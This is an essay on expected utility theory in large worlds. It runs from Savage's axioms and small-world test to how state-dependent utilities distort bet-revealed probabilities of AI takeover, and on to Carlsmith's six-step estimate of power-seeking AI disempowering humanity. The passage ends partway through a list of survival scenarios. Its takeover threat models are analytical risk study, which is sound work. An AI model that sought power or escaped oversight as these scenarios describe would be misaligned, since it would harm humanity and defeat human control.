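# Expected utility in large worlds: arguments about AI risk and the design of AI agents

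## What expected utility theory says and what Savage meant by a small world

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and statistics. A decision maker who follows it lists the possible outcomes of each choice, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the choice with the highest total. Decision theorists call this value "utility" to distinguish it from money. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli gave a classic example of the difference, in which a pauper comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, but the pauper could reasonably sell it for 9,000, because the first few thousand ducats would change his life far more than the last few thousand.

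In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences among gambles with known probabilities. Most decisions do not come with known probabilities. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954) removed that requirement by deriving both the probabilities and the utilities from the person's preferences. Savage also expressed doubts in the book about how large a problem anyone could treat this way, and those doubts now bear on arguments about AI risk and on the design of AI agents.

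### States, acts and consequences

For Savage, a state is a way the world might be, described in every respect that matters to the decision. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is something the person can choose, and Savage treats it as a rule that assigns a consequence to each state.

His example is a cook making an omelet, with five good eggs already in the bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, must either go into the omelet or go to waste. The cook can break it straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away unopened. Savage lists the six possible consequences but puts no numbers on them, so the utilities in brackets are assumed for illustration.

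| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, good egg wasted (7) | five-egg omelet (8) |

Write $P(s)$ for the probability of state $s$, $f(s)$ for the consequence of act $f$ in that state, and $u$ for utility. The expected utility of the act is then

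$$EU(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

If the cook thinks there is a 10% chance that the egg is rotten, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0. Breaking it into the saucer has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, and throwing it away has 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.1, so the bowl is narrowly best. At a 20% chance, the expected utilities are 8.0, 8.6 and 7.2, so the saucer is best. With these utilities, the bowl is best when the probability of a rotten egg is below 1/8, the saucer is best between 1/8 and 2/3, and throwing the egg away is best above 2/3.

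The cook might also not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. Savage thought this was very easy to fix by replacing the two states with four, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg spoils the omelet. He believed this method works in every case. However, each such fix makes the table bigger.

### The axioms and the theorem

The formula does not explain why anyone should choose this way. To answer that, Savage started from preferences between acts and imposed seven conditions on them, his axioms or "postulates".

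Savage's first postulate is that preferences form a complete ordering. For any two acts, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, and the preferences never form a cycle. When Savage caught himself preferring one act to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, he reported feeling much the same discomfort as when he held contradictory beliefs, and he never found it hard to reverse one of the three preferences. He was less sure about completeness. He wrote that leaving some pairs of acts unranked would reflect the feeling of being unable to decide, but he guessed that the idea would prove "a blind alley". He added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question.

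Completeness also requires an agent to rank acts that nobody could carry out, because Savage counts any assignment of consequences to states as an act. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, objects to having to rank such acts, for example making a coin flip determine whether a nuclear attack happens. It instead uses a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent's own actions are propositions like any others.

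The best-known condition is the sure-thing principle. A businessman wonders whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting to find out. Formally, if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to happen, the choice between them should not depend on what those shared consequences are. This condition is the main reason expected utility can be written as a simple sum over states. Critics attack it more than any other condition, notably with the Ellsberg problem, in which many people violate it when they do not know the odds.

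Savage also requires the ranking of consequences to be the same in every state. He tests this condition on a person who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket for a picnic. She prefers the suit, but would choose the racket if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. Her reversal would violate the condition if owning the suit or the racket were the consequence. Savage instead takes the consequences to be experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. As with the rotten egg, the condition holds once the consequences are described in enough detail.

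The first of the remaining axioms says that if a person would rather bet on rain than on snow for one prize, they must have the same preference for any other prize, so we can infer from their bets which event they think is more likely. The second says that the person must prefer some outcome to another. The third says that it must be possible to divide the world into pieces so small that changing what happens in any one of them would not change a strict preference. A long enough series of coin tosses provides such a division. The last axiom extends the sure-thing principle to acts with infinitely many consequences.

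Savage proved a representation theorem from these conditions. As Gaifman and Liu summarize it in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, any preference relation that satisfies the postulates determines a probability distribution over the states and a utility for each consequence, and one act is preferred to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The probability distribution is unique, and so are the utilities, except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales.

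The theorem derives probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. Someone who obeys the axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility, without needing to calculate it. Obeying the axioms does not make the person's beliefs accurate. A cook who is convinced that nearly every egg in the shop is rotten, and who throws eggs away accordingly, can satisfy all seven axioms. Savage accepted this. On his view of probability, two reasonable people with the same evidence may hold different credences, or degrees of belief. He proposed using the axioms mainly to check his own decisions for consistency and, where possible, to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones.

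### Two proverbs

If the omelet is ruined, the cook has to make a new decision about breakfast. Savage makes such later decisions part of the first one, so that each act is a plan that settles in advance what to do in each contingency. He would replace the act "break into the bowl" with "break into the bowl, and if that goes wrong have toast" and "break into the bowl, and if that goes wrong take the family to a restaurant". In section 2.5 of the book he summarizes this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", which he contrasts with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it".

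Taken to the limit, looking before leaping means choosing today a policy for the rest of one's life, in minute detail and taking into account every state the world might be in. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could do anything remotely like it, not because the person might later regret the plan. He thought we could not even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way, however narrowly we limited the set of states and acts.

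Savage nevertheless kept the "look before you leap" principle as the subject of his book. He argued that crossing bridges as one comes to them means taking on a fairly simple problem by artificially confining attention to a world small enough for the principle to apply. A small world, then, is a decision problem whose states, acts and consequences a person can list and weigh in advance. Savage could not say how to choose one. He believed the choice was a matter of judgment and experience, for which nobody could lay down complete and precise rules, but he took comfort in the fact that people get a lot of practice at it and mostly agree.

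The economist Ken Binmore thinks the restriction to small worlds severely limits Savage's theory. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, defines a large world as one with some bridges that you cannot cross before you come to them, and holds that the theory is valid only in small worlds. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that the axioms only require consistency, and asks why anyone should want to be consistent. Physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, although the two conflict where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain. Binmore thinks consistency is worth having when it results from a particular process. A person starts with a disorderly set of gut feelings. She asks what she would believe after each possible course of events, finds that the answers clash, and adjusts them until they fit together,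 giving more weight to the judgments she trusts more. Only then does she have a single set of starting probabilities from which all her later beliefs follow by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Applying the rule is mechanical, because she has already done the thinking.

Nobody can finish that work in a world too large to survey. When something happens that the person never examined, such as the credit crunch of 2007–2008, she may have good reason to rethink everything, including which of two other events she considers more likely, in ways that Bayes' rule would not allow. Such a change of mind would be irrational for someone who had already thought the event through, but Binmore thinks anyone else would be foolish not to reconsider.

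Savage's conduct, as well as his text, supports this account. When the economist Maurice Allais caught him in a pair of choices that violated the sure-thing principle, he went through a small version of this process of adjustment: he reconsidered, reversed one of the choices and said that he had corrected an error. But Savage used the phrase "utterly ridiculous" about planning a whole life, whereas Binmore reads it as a verdict on using the theory outside small worlds. A few pages earlier Savage had considered which world to use when one contains another, such as a single brown egg and the dozen it belongs to, and concluded that in principle taking the larger does no harm. He was even tempted to use one world, the entire history of the universe, for all purposes. He held back chiefly because the idea is vague and he doubted that anyone could make it precise without losing its generality.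 He added that small worlds are often simpler to work with. These reservations are about one all-embracing world and about convenience, and they do not imply that the axioms stop applying when a problem is large.

A lot hangs on the difference. Suppose somebody presents an expected utility calculation about a vast and unfamiliar problem. If Binmore is right, no theorem stands behind the result. The calculation may still be a useful model, and he allows that Bayesian decision theory is arguably as good a modelling tool as any on offer, but a person who rejects its conclusion has not thereby been irrational. On Savage's own remark the ideal calculation over the larger world remains the standard, even though nobody can carry it out, and the small calculation stands or falls by how well it agrees with the ideal one. A critic then has to point to something that the small world leaves out and that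 would change the answer. (Savage devised a formal test of this agreement.)

Savage and Binmore seem to disagree about whom the theory is about. Savage wrote about a highly idealized person who is already consistent, so a bigger world only gives her a bigger decision table. Binmore writes about someone who has yet to become consistent, and whether she can depends on the size of the world. Savage's "in principle" should be read literally, but Binmore's warning to people who use the theory doesn't depend on his reading of Savage, because real decision makers and real machines have yet to become consistent too.

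In *Savage Revisited* (1986), the statistician Glenn Shafer proposed that people construct their small worlds, along with many of the probabilities and preferences they put into them. He treated an expected utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the problem at hand with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. Sometimes the analogy is convincing, and sometimes another kind of argument is better. On this view, the theory has no special authority even in small worlds, but nobody can dismiss an expected utility argument merely because its subject is large.

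### Three ways for a world to be large

Savage and Binmore disagree about whether chess is a small world. Savage held that people cannot play chess by the "look before you leap" principle, which requires planning for every contingency in advance, whereas Binmore says that a game is a small world almost by definition. They can both be right, because "large" refers to at least three different conditions.

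A problem can be too complex to compute, even if clear rules generate every state and consequence, because there are far too many to go through. Even when all the possibilities are in the table, the evidence may be compatible with many different ways of assigning probabilities to them. Some states can also be missing from the table because nobody thought of them.

Drechsler's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* (2012), classifies uncertainty more finely, by subject and by severity. Uncertainty can be about what could be the case (conceptual), what is the case (empirical) or what is desirable (ethical). Under mild uncertainty, a person can assign precise probabilities to everything relevant. Under ambiguity, the person's information supports some beliefs but not precise probabilities, and under ignorance it supports neither. Savage's theory fits only mild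 empirical uncertainty.

Three conditions fall outside it in Drechsler's scheme. Ambiguity corresponds to the case of probabilities that the evidence leaves open, and state space uncertainty to the case of unforeseen states. She calls a state unforeseen when a person has left it off their list of possible states, which is different from giving it a probability of zero or lacking the concept. In her example, the nuclear meltdown in Japan after the tsunami, a planner knew what a meltdown was and would have given it some probability if asked, but had not put it on the list. Option uncertainty arises when a person does not know what an act would lead to even in a given state.

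Savage would treat option uncertainty the way he treated the rotten egg, by splitting states until each act has a definite consequence in each. Drechsler doubts that this always works. Suppose someone throws a ball and wonders exactly where it will land. If the world is not deterministic, no description of the wind, angle and speed determines the landing spot. If it is, the thrower still could not think of all the relevant conditions, and even with a complete list she would have no idea how likely most of them were. Splitting the states then replaces uncertainty about consequences with ambiguity about states. All the repairs Drechsler examines only move the uncertainty to another part of the decision table. This seems the strongest reply to Savage's confidence that one can always refine the states, and it applies even to ordinary problems.

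Computational complexity is not among Drechsler's types, but chess shows why it should be treated separately. The rules determine every legal position, move and result, so nothing in the game is unforeseen in her sense. Whether White can force a win is a mathematical question with a definite answer. Savage noted in a footnote that his idealized person cannot be uncertain about any decidable mathematical proposition, meaning one that a proof or a finite calculation could settle. Such a person would know any digit of π on demand and, by the same reasoning, how a perfectly played game of chess ends. Human players do not know this because they lack computing power, not evidence about the world.

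Chess programs have made great progress in handling this kind of largeness. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and no human can now compete with the best programs. A typical program looks some number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, treats those scores as if they were final outcomes, picks a move, and starts again after the opponent's reply. It builds a new small world at every turn. Savage was right that nobody can play chess by looking all the way ahead, but a sequence of well-chosen small worlds is enough to beat the best human players.

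A chess program can assume that its opponent will make the best reply, so it doesn't need probabilities for the opponent's moves. Where its designers do want probabilities, such as the chance of winning from a given position, the program can estimate them by playing itself millions of times and counting the results. The rules also determine every position that can arise. Skill at chess is therefore evidence that a good approximation can replace an impossible calculation when the states are known and feedback is plentiful, but it is hardly evidence, in either direction, about problems where the probabilities are open or the list of states is incomplete. Binmore, in *Rational Decisions*, counts scientific discovery and macroeconomics as large worlds, and the difficulties there are mostly of those two kinds.

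The same is true of two tasks in AI safety. The first is judging arguments about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. People who make these arguments typically multiply a probability of takeover by the size of the loss and conclude that even a small probability justifies large efforts at prevention. There are no past takeovers from which to estimate that probability, and a takeover may happen in a way nobody has thought of. The second task is designing an AI agent meant to maximize expected utility, or judging one that somebody else has built. Like a chess program, the agent has limited computing power, but it acts in a world whose rules its designers did not write.

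## Checking whether a simplified decision problem can stand in for the full one

Savage set out his test in section 5.5 of *The Foundations of Statistics*. The test compares a small world, or simplified decision problem, with the "grand world", an idealized problem in which a person decides once and for all how to live and the list of possible states is complete. Savage admitted to using the idea of a grand world "tongue in cheek" because he had no better way to explain what a small world simplifies.

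### Small worlds inside the grand world

In Savage's example, a man called Jones is deciding whether to spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep the money. Each option is a gamble on how the rest of his life turns out, although the simplest analysis treats all three as sure enjoyments. The convertible is more fragile than the sedan, and makes up for it only if Jones gets the long holiday in a warm place that he hopes for. He would regret buying either car if a family illness caused a financial emergency, and he would be glad of almost any durable purchase if prices were about to soar.

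Savage built this into his definitions. A small-world state is a set of grand-world states, so "the egg is rotten" covers every complete description of the world in which the egg is rotten. A small-world consequence, such as owning a convertible, is a grand-world act because it leads to different experiences in different grand-world states. A small-world act assigns one of these consequences to each small-world state, like a lottery ticket whose possible prizes, in Savage's list, include a car, a goat and a firing squad. Each small-world act therefore corresponds to a single grand-world act, and Savage assumes that the person ranks small-world acts in the same order as the corresponding grand-world acts.

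A small world is a microcosm if it satisfies the seven axioms and its probabilities and utilities agree with those of the grand world. The probability of each small-world event must equal the total probability of the grand-world states it contains, and the utility of each small-world consequence must equal its expected utility in the grand world.

Some of the axioms hold automatically. If a person's preferences are complete and obey the sure-thing principle in the grand world, the same is true in the small world. Others need checking, including the rule that she must rank the consequences the same way in every state. Savage thought people could usually make a small world meet all the conditions by enlarging it a little. He called a small world that satisfies the axioms a pseudo-microcosm, whether or not its probabilities and utilities match those of the grand world. He proved that the utilities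 always match, which he found somewhat surprising, but the probabilities may not.

### How bets can reveal the wrong probability

Take two small-world consequences, $g$ and $h$, with $h$ the better one, and a small-world event $B$. Consider a bet that yields $h$ if $B$ happens and $g$ otherwise. Compared with getting $g$ for certain, the bet adds the advantage of $h$ over $g$, but only in the states that belong to $B$. Getting $h$ for certain adds that advantage in every state. The probability that the person's bets reveal is the ratio of the two:

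$$Q(B)=\frac{E[(h-g)\text{ on }B]}{E[h-g]}=P(B)\times\frac{E[h-g\mid B]}{E[h-g]}.$$

Here $E$ is the expected value in the grand world and $P$ is the person's actual credence. The revealed probability $Q(B)$ equals $P(B)$ only if the average advantage of $h$ over $g$ is the same when $B$ happens as it is overall.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. A woman has a credence of 0.2 in an AI takeover. Someone offers her bets for a cash prize. The prize would be worth 1 unit of utility to her without a takeover but only 0.1 with one, because money would then buy very little. Winning nothing is worth 0.

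| Act | Takeover (0.2) | No takeover (0.8) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for certain | 0.1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Prize only if there is a takeover | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Prize only if there is no takeover | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

A raffle ticket with probability $p$ of winning the same prize is worth $0.82p$ to her. She is therefore indifferent between the takeover bet and a raffle ticket with a 0.02/0.82 chance of winning, or about 2.4%. An observer who assumes the prize is worth the same to her in both states will conclude that she thinks a takeover has a 2.4% chance.

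Her choices among these bets are all correct. If she can have either the takeover bet or a raffle ticket with a 5% chance of winning, she should take the ticket, which is worth 0.041 to her, while the bet is worth 0.02. Using the figure of 2.4%, the observer can predict this choice and correctly rank every other bet for this prize. But the figure can mislead the observer about a decision with different stakes. Suppose that a takeover would reduce her utility by 100 units, and that a precaution would certainly prevent it but reduce her utility by 5 units. At her actual credence, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 20 units, so she should take it. At 2.4%, it would prevent an expected loss of only 2.4 units, and the observer would wrongly conclude that she shouldn't.

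Savage's own mathematical example has the same structure. Its only consequences are nothing and various multiples of one prize, whose value changes with the state. The person's choices then don't show that anything is wrong, because bets for all these prizes imply the same false probability. A different kind of prize can expose the problem, such as tinned food worth 0.05 to the woman whether or not there is a takeover. If she had to choose between a bet on takeover and a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of winning, she would take the raffle ticket if the prize were cash and the bet if it were food. These choices break Savage's rule that a person's bets should rank events in the same order whatever the prize.

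Bets for cash alone cannot settle what she believes. She would make the same choices whether she gave a takeover a 2.4% chance and valued the cash equally in both states, or gave it a 20% chance and valued the cash only a tenth as much in a takeover. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, argue that Savage's small-world problem is one case of this ambiguity, in which two equivalent descriptions of a person's choices treat different acts as having a constant value. They prove that one can recover a unique answer by adding hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state of nature. In the example, a spinner with known odds would decide both whether a takeover happens and whether the woman gets the cash. Her preferences among such spinners would show how much the cash is worth to her in each state. But nobody can offer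 her a spinner that causes a takeover, so the method has to rely on what she says she would choose.

The price of a prediction-market contract that pays out after an AI catastrophe would have the same flaw. Traders who expect the catastrophe to leave them dead or with nothing to buy will pay little for the contract, however likely they think the catastrophe is, so its price is not comparable with published takeover estimates unless corrected for this. Paying in advance avoids much of this problem. Suppose a sceptic gives the woman money now, and she pays back 1 unit later if there has been no takeover. If we ignore interest and assume that money now is worth as much to her as money later without a takeover, she should accept any advance above 0.8 units, and this threshold reveals her 20% credence in a takeover. The value of money after a takeover no longer matters, because no payment takes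 place then. Interest rates and doubts about whether she will repay would still distort a real bet of this kind.

### Fresh eggs and other refinements

To know that a pseudo-microcosm is a true microcosm, one has to know that learning that a small-world event has occurred would not change how much better one prize is than another. Savage conceded that this seemed impossible to verify "without taking the grand world much too seriously". Two prizes that each kept the same value in every grand-world state would guarantee it, but after a conversation with Francesco Brambilla, he had to accept that even conceiving of such a prize also requires taking the grand world seriously.

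He could point to cases that seemed safe. In a lottery, for example, the number drawn affects an ordinary person's life only through the lottery's rules, unless a friend also holds a ticket. He felt that he was unlikely to be misled by a false microcosm, but he called his failure to find a usable criterion "ground for caution". His confidence seems reasonable for lotteries, but an AI takeover would change the value of nearly everything a person could win.

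As Drechsler recounts, Shafer pressed the objection by imagining a breakfast guest who can tell whether eggs are less than 36 hours old. The cook then has to split both "good" and "rotten" into fresh and stale, and the single consequence of a six-egg omelet becomes two, an ordinary omelet and a superior one that Shafer calls a "Nero Wolfe omelet". She can now work out the probability that the sixth egg is good either by adding the probabilities of "good and fresh" and "good and stale" or by observing her own bets in the original table. The two answers can differ. For instance, if fresh eggs are less likely to be rotten, an omelet is worth more on average when the sixth egg is good, so her bets for omelets will exaggerate her confidence that the egg is good.

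The table could be refined further, for example by asking about the butter. Shafer called the grand world, where such refinements are supposed to end, "an outrageous fiction", and pointed out that nobody can verify whether their small-world probabilities agree with it. This is a serious objection to using the grand world to certify that a small world is good enough. It is a weaker objection to comparing one table with a slightly finer one, which anybody can do, as Shafer's own example shows.

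Two theorems also support refining the simplified problem further while doing so takes little effort. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot reduce a rational agent's expected utility, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a similar theorem for an agent who refines its values. But thinking takes time, and neither theorem determines when a person with limited time should stop.

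Savage himself wrote in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the consequences he had described were "not ultimate" and that an ultimate analysis probably did not exist. Modica (1991) quotes the letter in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, which drops the comparison with the grand world and models a person who suspects that her own list of states is incomplete. In Savage's theory, having a consequence is equivalent to choosing an act that leads to it in every listed state, but Modica's decision maker distinguishes between the two. She values a good consequence more highly than an act that seems to guarantee it, because the act may bring surprises. For the same reason, she considers a bad consequence worse than an act that seems certain to lead to it. These differences are larger the less she trusts her model.

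### Why grouping outcomes can still be safe

Under expected utility theory, merging any number of outcomes leaves a gamble's value unchanged, as long as each merged outcome is given the probability-weighted average utility of the outcomes it replaces. Some rival theories lack this advantage. Suppose a gamble has three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 2. Its expected utility is 1. If we merge the two worst outcomes into one with a probability of 2/3 and a utility of 1/2, their average, the expected utility is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2, which is still 1.

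In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) show that a simplified problem can have a different value from the full one under risk-weighted expected utility, a theory the philosopher Lara Buchak developed to allow for caution. Her formula starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, a gamble with equal chances of outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2 is worth 0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. The two worst outcomes, taken as a gamble of their own, are worth (1/2)² = 1/4. Replacing them with a single outcome of that value lowers the value of the whole gamble to 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Buchak accepts that people should therefore apply her theory only to outcomes that include everything they care about.

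That requirement causes trouble for risk-weighted theory's best-known application. Most people prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. Expected utility theory forbids this combination, though Savage himself chose this way when Allais gave him a similar pair of choices. Risk-weighted theory allows it when the million is safe, but a millionaire can still fall ill or lose everything in a lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg modeled this background uncertainty as a bell curve around each prize, with a standard deviation of one fifth of the utility of the first million. The risk-weighted value of the million was then 0.887, against 0.900 for the gamble, so the theory recommended the same choices as expected utility. With less background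 uncertainty they could recover the usual preferences, but only under assumptions they found implausible. They conclude that someone who needs a simplified table should use expected utility in it even if they accept Buchak's theory, because the two theories mostly agree in the grand world.

This defence depends on grouping outcomes correctly. In the takeover example, the cash prize in a correct table has a utility of 0.1 if there is a takeover and 1 if there isn't, and the probability of takeover is the 20% credence. In the observer's table, the prize has a utility of 0.82 in both cases, and a lower probability of 2.4% offsets the difference. Both tables rank the bets correctly. Someone who combined the 20% credence with the utility of 0.82 would value the takeover bet at 0.164 instead of 0.02, about eight times too much.

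Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, show that a person can ignore the things she has not considered and still make the right choice if two conditions hold. The first is that her beliefs about what she has considered are independent of everything else. The second is that her utility divides into a part that depends on what she has considered and a part that depends on the rest. These parts can be added together, with or without a constant multiple of their product. If they are only added, she does not need independence. A person meets the utility condition if all her outcomes are amounts of money and her aversion to a given risk does not change with her wealth. An AI takeover would make both conditions harder to meet, since it would change how likely many other events are and how much they matter.

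A person can obey Savage's axioms overall and still look irrational in one small world if it is connected to others in ways nobody has modelled. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* shows that the axioms do not guarantee that maximizing expected utility is optimal in a small world unless lotteries in different small worlds are independent. Without independence, the best rule for the small world may be one that economists usually present as a rival to expected utility, such as a model of elation and disappointment. An apparent violation of the axioms may therefore mean that the model of the small world omits a connection to another one.

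Critics who reject probabilistic decision theory altogether because of the small-world problem need an alternative that avoids it. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, considers the case for Conviction Narrative Theory, which holds that people facing deep uncertainty decide using narratives they find convincing. He accuses its proponents of a double standard, because they fault probabilistic approaches for failing on grand-world problems but praise their own theory for how it handles small-world ones. He thinks the comparison is much less clear when both are held to the same standard. A story about how AI might take over leaves out possibilities, just as a decision table does. Greco's argument is a good answer to critics who reject probabilistic decision theory altogether, but it gives no reason to trust any particular decision table.

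Analysts can also use several small worlds at once. In scenario-focused decision analysis, they fix the most disputed uncertainties at different values in each scenario, then do a separate expected utility analysis in each one. *Axiomatizing the Bayesian Paradigm in Parallel Small Worlds* provides axioms for this practice, which Savage's axioms do not immediately cover. The method can help people understand how they would respond to different futures, but each scenario is still a small world that needs checking.

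### When a new state turns up

Even a careful check can miss a state that nobody has thought of. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, distinguishes such unforeseen states from states that are too coarse, as when a planner allows for a tsunami without asking which direction it would come from. The planner can split a coarse state, but has to add an unforeseen one to the decision table.

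When a person discovers a new state, the probabilities of the old states all shrink in the same proportion. Dietrich derives this rule from six axioms, which reduce to Savage's when awareness never changes. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø had found a closely related pattern, which they called "reverse Bayesianism". Bayes' rule scales up the remaining probabilities when evidence rules out a state, while discovering a state scales the existing ones down. If two states each have a probability of 0.5 and a newly discovered third state gets 0.2, the old ones fall to 0.4 each. If the person later rules out the new state, Bayes' rule returns them to 0.5.

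Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how much probability a newly discovered state should get, and a decision can depend on that. Suppose a risky act yields 10 in the first of two equally likely states and nothing in the second, while a safe act always yields 4. The risky act is initially better, with an expected utility of 5. If a third state is discovered in which the risky act also yields nothing, and that state has probability $\varepsilon$, the risky act's expected utility falls to $5(1-\varepsilon)$. It remains better if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 and becomes worse above that.

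A surprise like Binmore's credit crunch may also be a good reason to rethink the old ratios. The rule of keeping them makes most sense when the discovery doesn't affect the evidence for the old states.

A different problem is that splitting a state can lower the total probability a person assigns to it. In one of Dietrich's examples, a person considers a war between two countries likely when she thinks of it as a single event. When she splits it into an attack by one country and an attack by the other, both seem implausible, and the total falls. Dietrich's proportionality rule allows this, but a stricter condition he discusses does not. The same could happen to someone who first estimates the probability of an AI takeover as a whole and then adds up the probabilities of particular routes to it.

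### A checklist for small worlds

Although nobody can carry out Savage's full test, a reader can still check a lot about an expected utility argument, such as one with the states "takeover" and "no takeover".

1. Write down what each entry in the table covers. "No takeover" includes both a flourishing century and a nuclear war, so its utility has to be an average. The average may also differ between acts: a ban on advanced AI and a research programme on AI safety might both prevent a takeover but leave very different worlds behind.
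2. Find out where the probabilities come from. If they come from bets or prices, estimate what the winnings would be worth in each state, or see whether a different kind of prize gives the same answer.
3. Split the state or consequence that matters most and calculate again. If the best act changes, use the finer table and try another split.
4. Apply the same tests to any rival method, including a plausible story or an appeal to common sense.
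5. Work out how probable an overlooked state would have to be to reverse the decision, assuming that the recommended act does badly in it. If the answer is one in five, the recommendation can survive a fair amount of ignorance. If it is one in a thousand, the recommendation depends on a list of states being almost complete.

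## Putting a probability on AI takeover

No AI takeover has happened, so we can't estimate its probability from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Smaller accidents don't help much. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths from AI would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, because it would describe current technology and not the future systems that people worry about. Bets are flawed too, because a takeover would change what the winnings are worth, as the previous section described. Most published probabilities therefore come from people who break the question into smaller ones, or from surveys that ask experts and practised forecasters for a number.

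### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

The best-known breakdown is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, with a reasonably accurate understanding of what power over people would achieve. He splits a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps have happened, so that he can multiply them.

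| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than \$1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
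| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that bypass one of the steps. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

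Small changes to the probability of each step make a large difference to the product. Six steps at 0.5 each give 1.6%, six at 0.6 give 4.7%, and six at 0.7 give 11.8%. Hardly anyone could justify choosing 0.7 over 0.5 as the chance that, say, governments fail to contain a badly behaved AI system, yet choosing 0.7 at every step multiplies the answer by more than seven. When Carlsmith used low and high values that he found defensible, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

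The estimate also depends on the number of steps. Suppose a cautious person gives any claim about the future of AI a probability of about 60%. Multiplying the probabilities gives 21.6% for three steps, 4.7% for six and 0.2% for twelve, although the catastrophe is the same in each case. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy". People make it partly because they find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had already happened.

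Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard to control, in which case each of six steps has a 90% chance, or easy to control, in which case each has a 30% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying these chances as if the steps were independent gives a 4.7% chance that all six happen. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is 26.6%. It is higher because each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, so the probability of the second step should rise to 75% once the first has happened, and that of the third to 84% once the first two have.

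Carlsmith accepts that long chains can bias an estimate downward. He replies that a short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can also mislead by hiding how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three steps at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak reassurance, as he admits, because he already had the longer version in mind and tried to make the numbers agree. The short version drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it should be at least as probable as the long one, but it comes to 4.6% and the long one to 5.1%. The inconsistency is trivial next to the uncertainty in every step, though it shows how hard it is to keep even one person's estimates consistent.

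*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the more basic objection that Carlsmith's framing may bias readers toward low estimates, because it treats safety as the default unless a catastrophe occurs. The reviewer would rather ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. He compares his objection to one by Nate Soares, who thinks it may be more natural to see many separate ways for things to go wrong than one chain of events that must all happen.

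### Counting the ways to survive

Three philosophers start from survival instead. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways in which humanity could avoid destruction by AI:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems emerge, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
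- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so.

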